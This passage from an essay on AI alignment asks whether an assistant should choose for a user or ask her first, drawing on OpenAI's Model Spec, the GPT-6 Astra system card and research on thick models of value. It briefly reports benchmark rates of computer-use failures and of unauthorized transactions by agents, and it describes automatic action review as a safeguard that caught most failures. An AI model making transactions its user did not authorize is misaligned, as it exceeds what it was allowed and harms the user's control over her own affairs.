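Learning people's priorities directly, as Flanigan and Si suggest, could reveal the reasons behind their preferences, which comparisons and prices do not. If a user says she leaves good seats to others because taking them is wrong, her assistant can apply that reason to mangoes and parking spaces too. It can also infer that she would think it wrong to have software take the seat for her. But people's accounts of their reasons can be unreliable. Wu's participants, for example, defended replies they had rejected.

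Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so whoever selects them needs a theory of what people value. Integrity, for instance, shows only in particular trade-offs, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. Similarly, nobody would ask a user to compare an apple she picks with one she is given unless they already suspected that she cares who picks.

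Asking before acting can do harm, because the question changes who chooses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the woman would regard the assistant's booking as her own choice. Booking the good seat without asking is then worth 0.4 points more on average than booking the plain one. If the assistant asks, "Shall I book the place next to the guest of honour?", the decision is certainly hers, and she will usually say no. She then loses that 0.4 points, even if answering takes no time. A general question months earlier might do less harm, though she could feel responsible for that answer too.

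### When deployed agents ask

Developers already use this last remedy, and OpenAI has published some of its rules for it. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, combines rules with defaults that users and developers can override. It aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

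*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes how the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but "waits for your input on consequential decisions".

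Part of the rule is learned, because the model itself judges which actions are routine or consequential. OpenAI normally adds two safeguards outside the model for users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, a confirmation policy and an automatic review of actions, but it left both out of one safety comparison with other companies' models. On its internal safety benchmark for computer use, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% without the automatic review and 4.3% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 2.4% and 1.8%. At least on this benchmark, the review prevented most of the older model's failures, while the newer model's low failure rate comes mostly from training. When an action is stopped in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review it before the task continues, whereas a task that runs through the programming interface ends.

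These rules are based on consequences and permission, so they don't cover the woman's preferences about who chooses. An agent that follows them would probably choose a seat at dinner, since that is a routine gap in its instructions. It would probably order the book too, since both books are equally good. It would be most likely to ask her about the ticket, which affects two other people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions. That improves safety, but it doesn't address her case, because she had authorized the assistant to book her a seat.

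A user can fix some of this herself with a standing instruction such as "always let me pick presents", if she thinks of it beforehand. Someone who ignores a question may get the good seat without having told anybody to take it, which could suit the woman well unless she feels that her silence was an answer. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about dots, its always-on agents. The more an agent does unprompted, the more its acts resemble an unrequested gift, and the fewer chances a user has to say that she would have liked to choose.

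### Roles and richer descriptions of value

Some researchers think that matching a person's preferences is the wrong goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a general-purpose assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out collectively. Such an assistant respects other people's interests and does not carry preferences from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and does not pretend to know which option is better.

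This ideal would have helped with the dinner, where the assistant assumed that the woman would take for herself whatever she would accept from someone else. It might also have saved the brother's present. But it would make the error with the ticket more likely, and an assistant that respected Dr Chang's autonomy in this way would leave her with the decision she wants to escape. One could amend the ideal, since a good human assistant also knows when to relieve someone of a burden. The AI would then have to know which hard choices this particular person wants to make herself, which again depends on her preferences.

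An assistant's role could at least give it a starting point. Earp and colleagues imagine a chatbot that tells a lonely user it can't discuss her personal life, which looks like a malfunction in a mental health app but a sensible boundary in a maths tutor. People may also have expectations about who decides in each role, so that a travel agent picks the connecting flight and a friend may insist that you have the last mango. An AI's role is harder to read than a friend's because, as Earp and colleagues note, the company behind the AI shapes the relationship. A guest can take her host's insistence as kindness, while a user might wonder what the provider gains from an AI's insistence. A role also provides only a default, since two people with the same travel assistant can want opposite things from it.

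Edelman and colleagues want richer descriptions of what people value, which they call thick models of value. They object that a preference ordering looks the same whether someone puts work before relationships out of ambition or under social pressure. The guest who leaves the good chair poses the same problem, since any of four reasons could explain the choice. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about a difficult case and records what they pay attention to when they decide, instead of which answer they favor. "I look at whether the others still have somewhere comfortable to sit" would fit this format and would also apply when an assistant books the seats.

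They also want these models to separate values from tastes, fads and outside pressure. This is a sensible way to protect against addictive products, but it could remove some of the preferences at issue here. Discomfort at other people's looks is a response to social pressure, and a wish to pick one's own lottery seems to be only a taste. A strict filter might keep the guest's moral commitment and discard the rest. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because Edelman and colleagues describe it as "still mostly theoretical".

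### Learning it from ordinary text and feedback

A defender of preference models can reply that none of this needs special methods. Before a language model sees any comparisons, it has learned from an enormous amount of writing, much of it about people who won't take the last slice, resent a decision made without consulting them, or are grateful to someone who made one for them. The results on identification don't refute this defence, because they only show what comparisons cannot reveal when the chooser stays the same, and novels and advice columns are a different kind of data.

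Ordinary feedback may also contain more comparisons across choosers than anyone intended. Suppose a user asks for a flight, and one reply says that the assistant has booked a window seat while the other asks whether the user would like a window or an aisle. The assistant chooses the seat in the first and the user chooses in the second, so an annotator who prefers the second reveals something about the value of choosing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* opposes preference matching, but it helps the defence by arguing that annotators usually judge whether a reply meets a standard such as helpfulness, and that existing methods therefore already teach an AI the norms of its role.

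The defence is convincing for conventions. A model trained on a wide range of text has probably learned more about garden parties than it could from any annotation form. Individual differences are harder to learn. A model can learn from text that some people like to choose and others don't, but not which kind of person this user is, and the psychological scales that Freundt and colleagues tried did not predict who likes to choose. Her own remarks would help. If she once told the assistant that she had wanted to pick the book herself, it could learn as much about this preference from that remark as from a great many comparisons of books.

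The accidental comparisons are also hypothetical, since the annotator won't take the flight. People in the donation experiment declined to let an AI decide a little more often when the donation was hypothetical, so such data may slightly exaggerate how much people want an AI to ask them.

Developers need a way to check whether a model has learned the right rule. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam from an AI instructed to be helpful. Supplying the answers, refusing, and explaining the ideas behind them are all compatible with the word "helpful". They argue that follow-up questions only postpone the difficulty, because the AI still has no criterion for when it has understood what the person values. For preferences about who chooses, developers can do a partial check without a full theory of value. They could describe the dinner,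 the present and the ticket to the model, change only the chooser, and compare its predictions with what the user says about each version.
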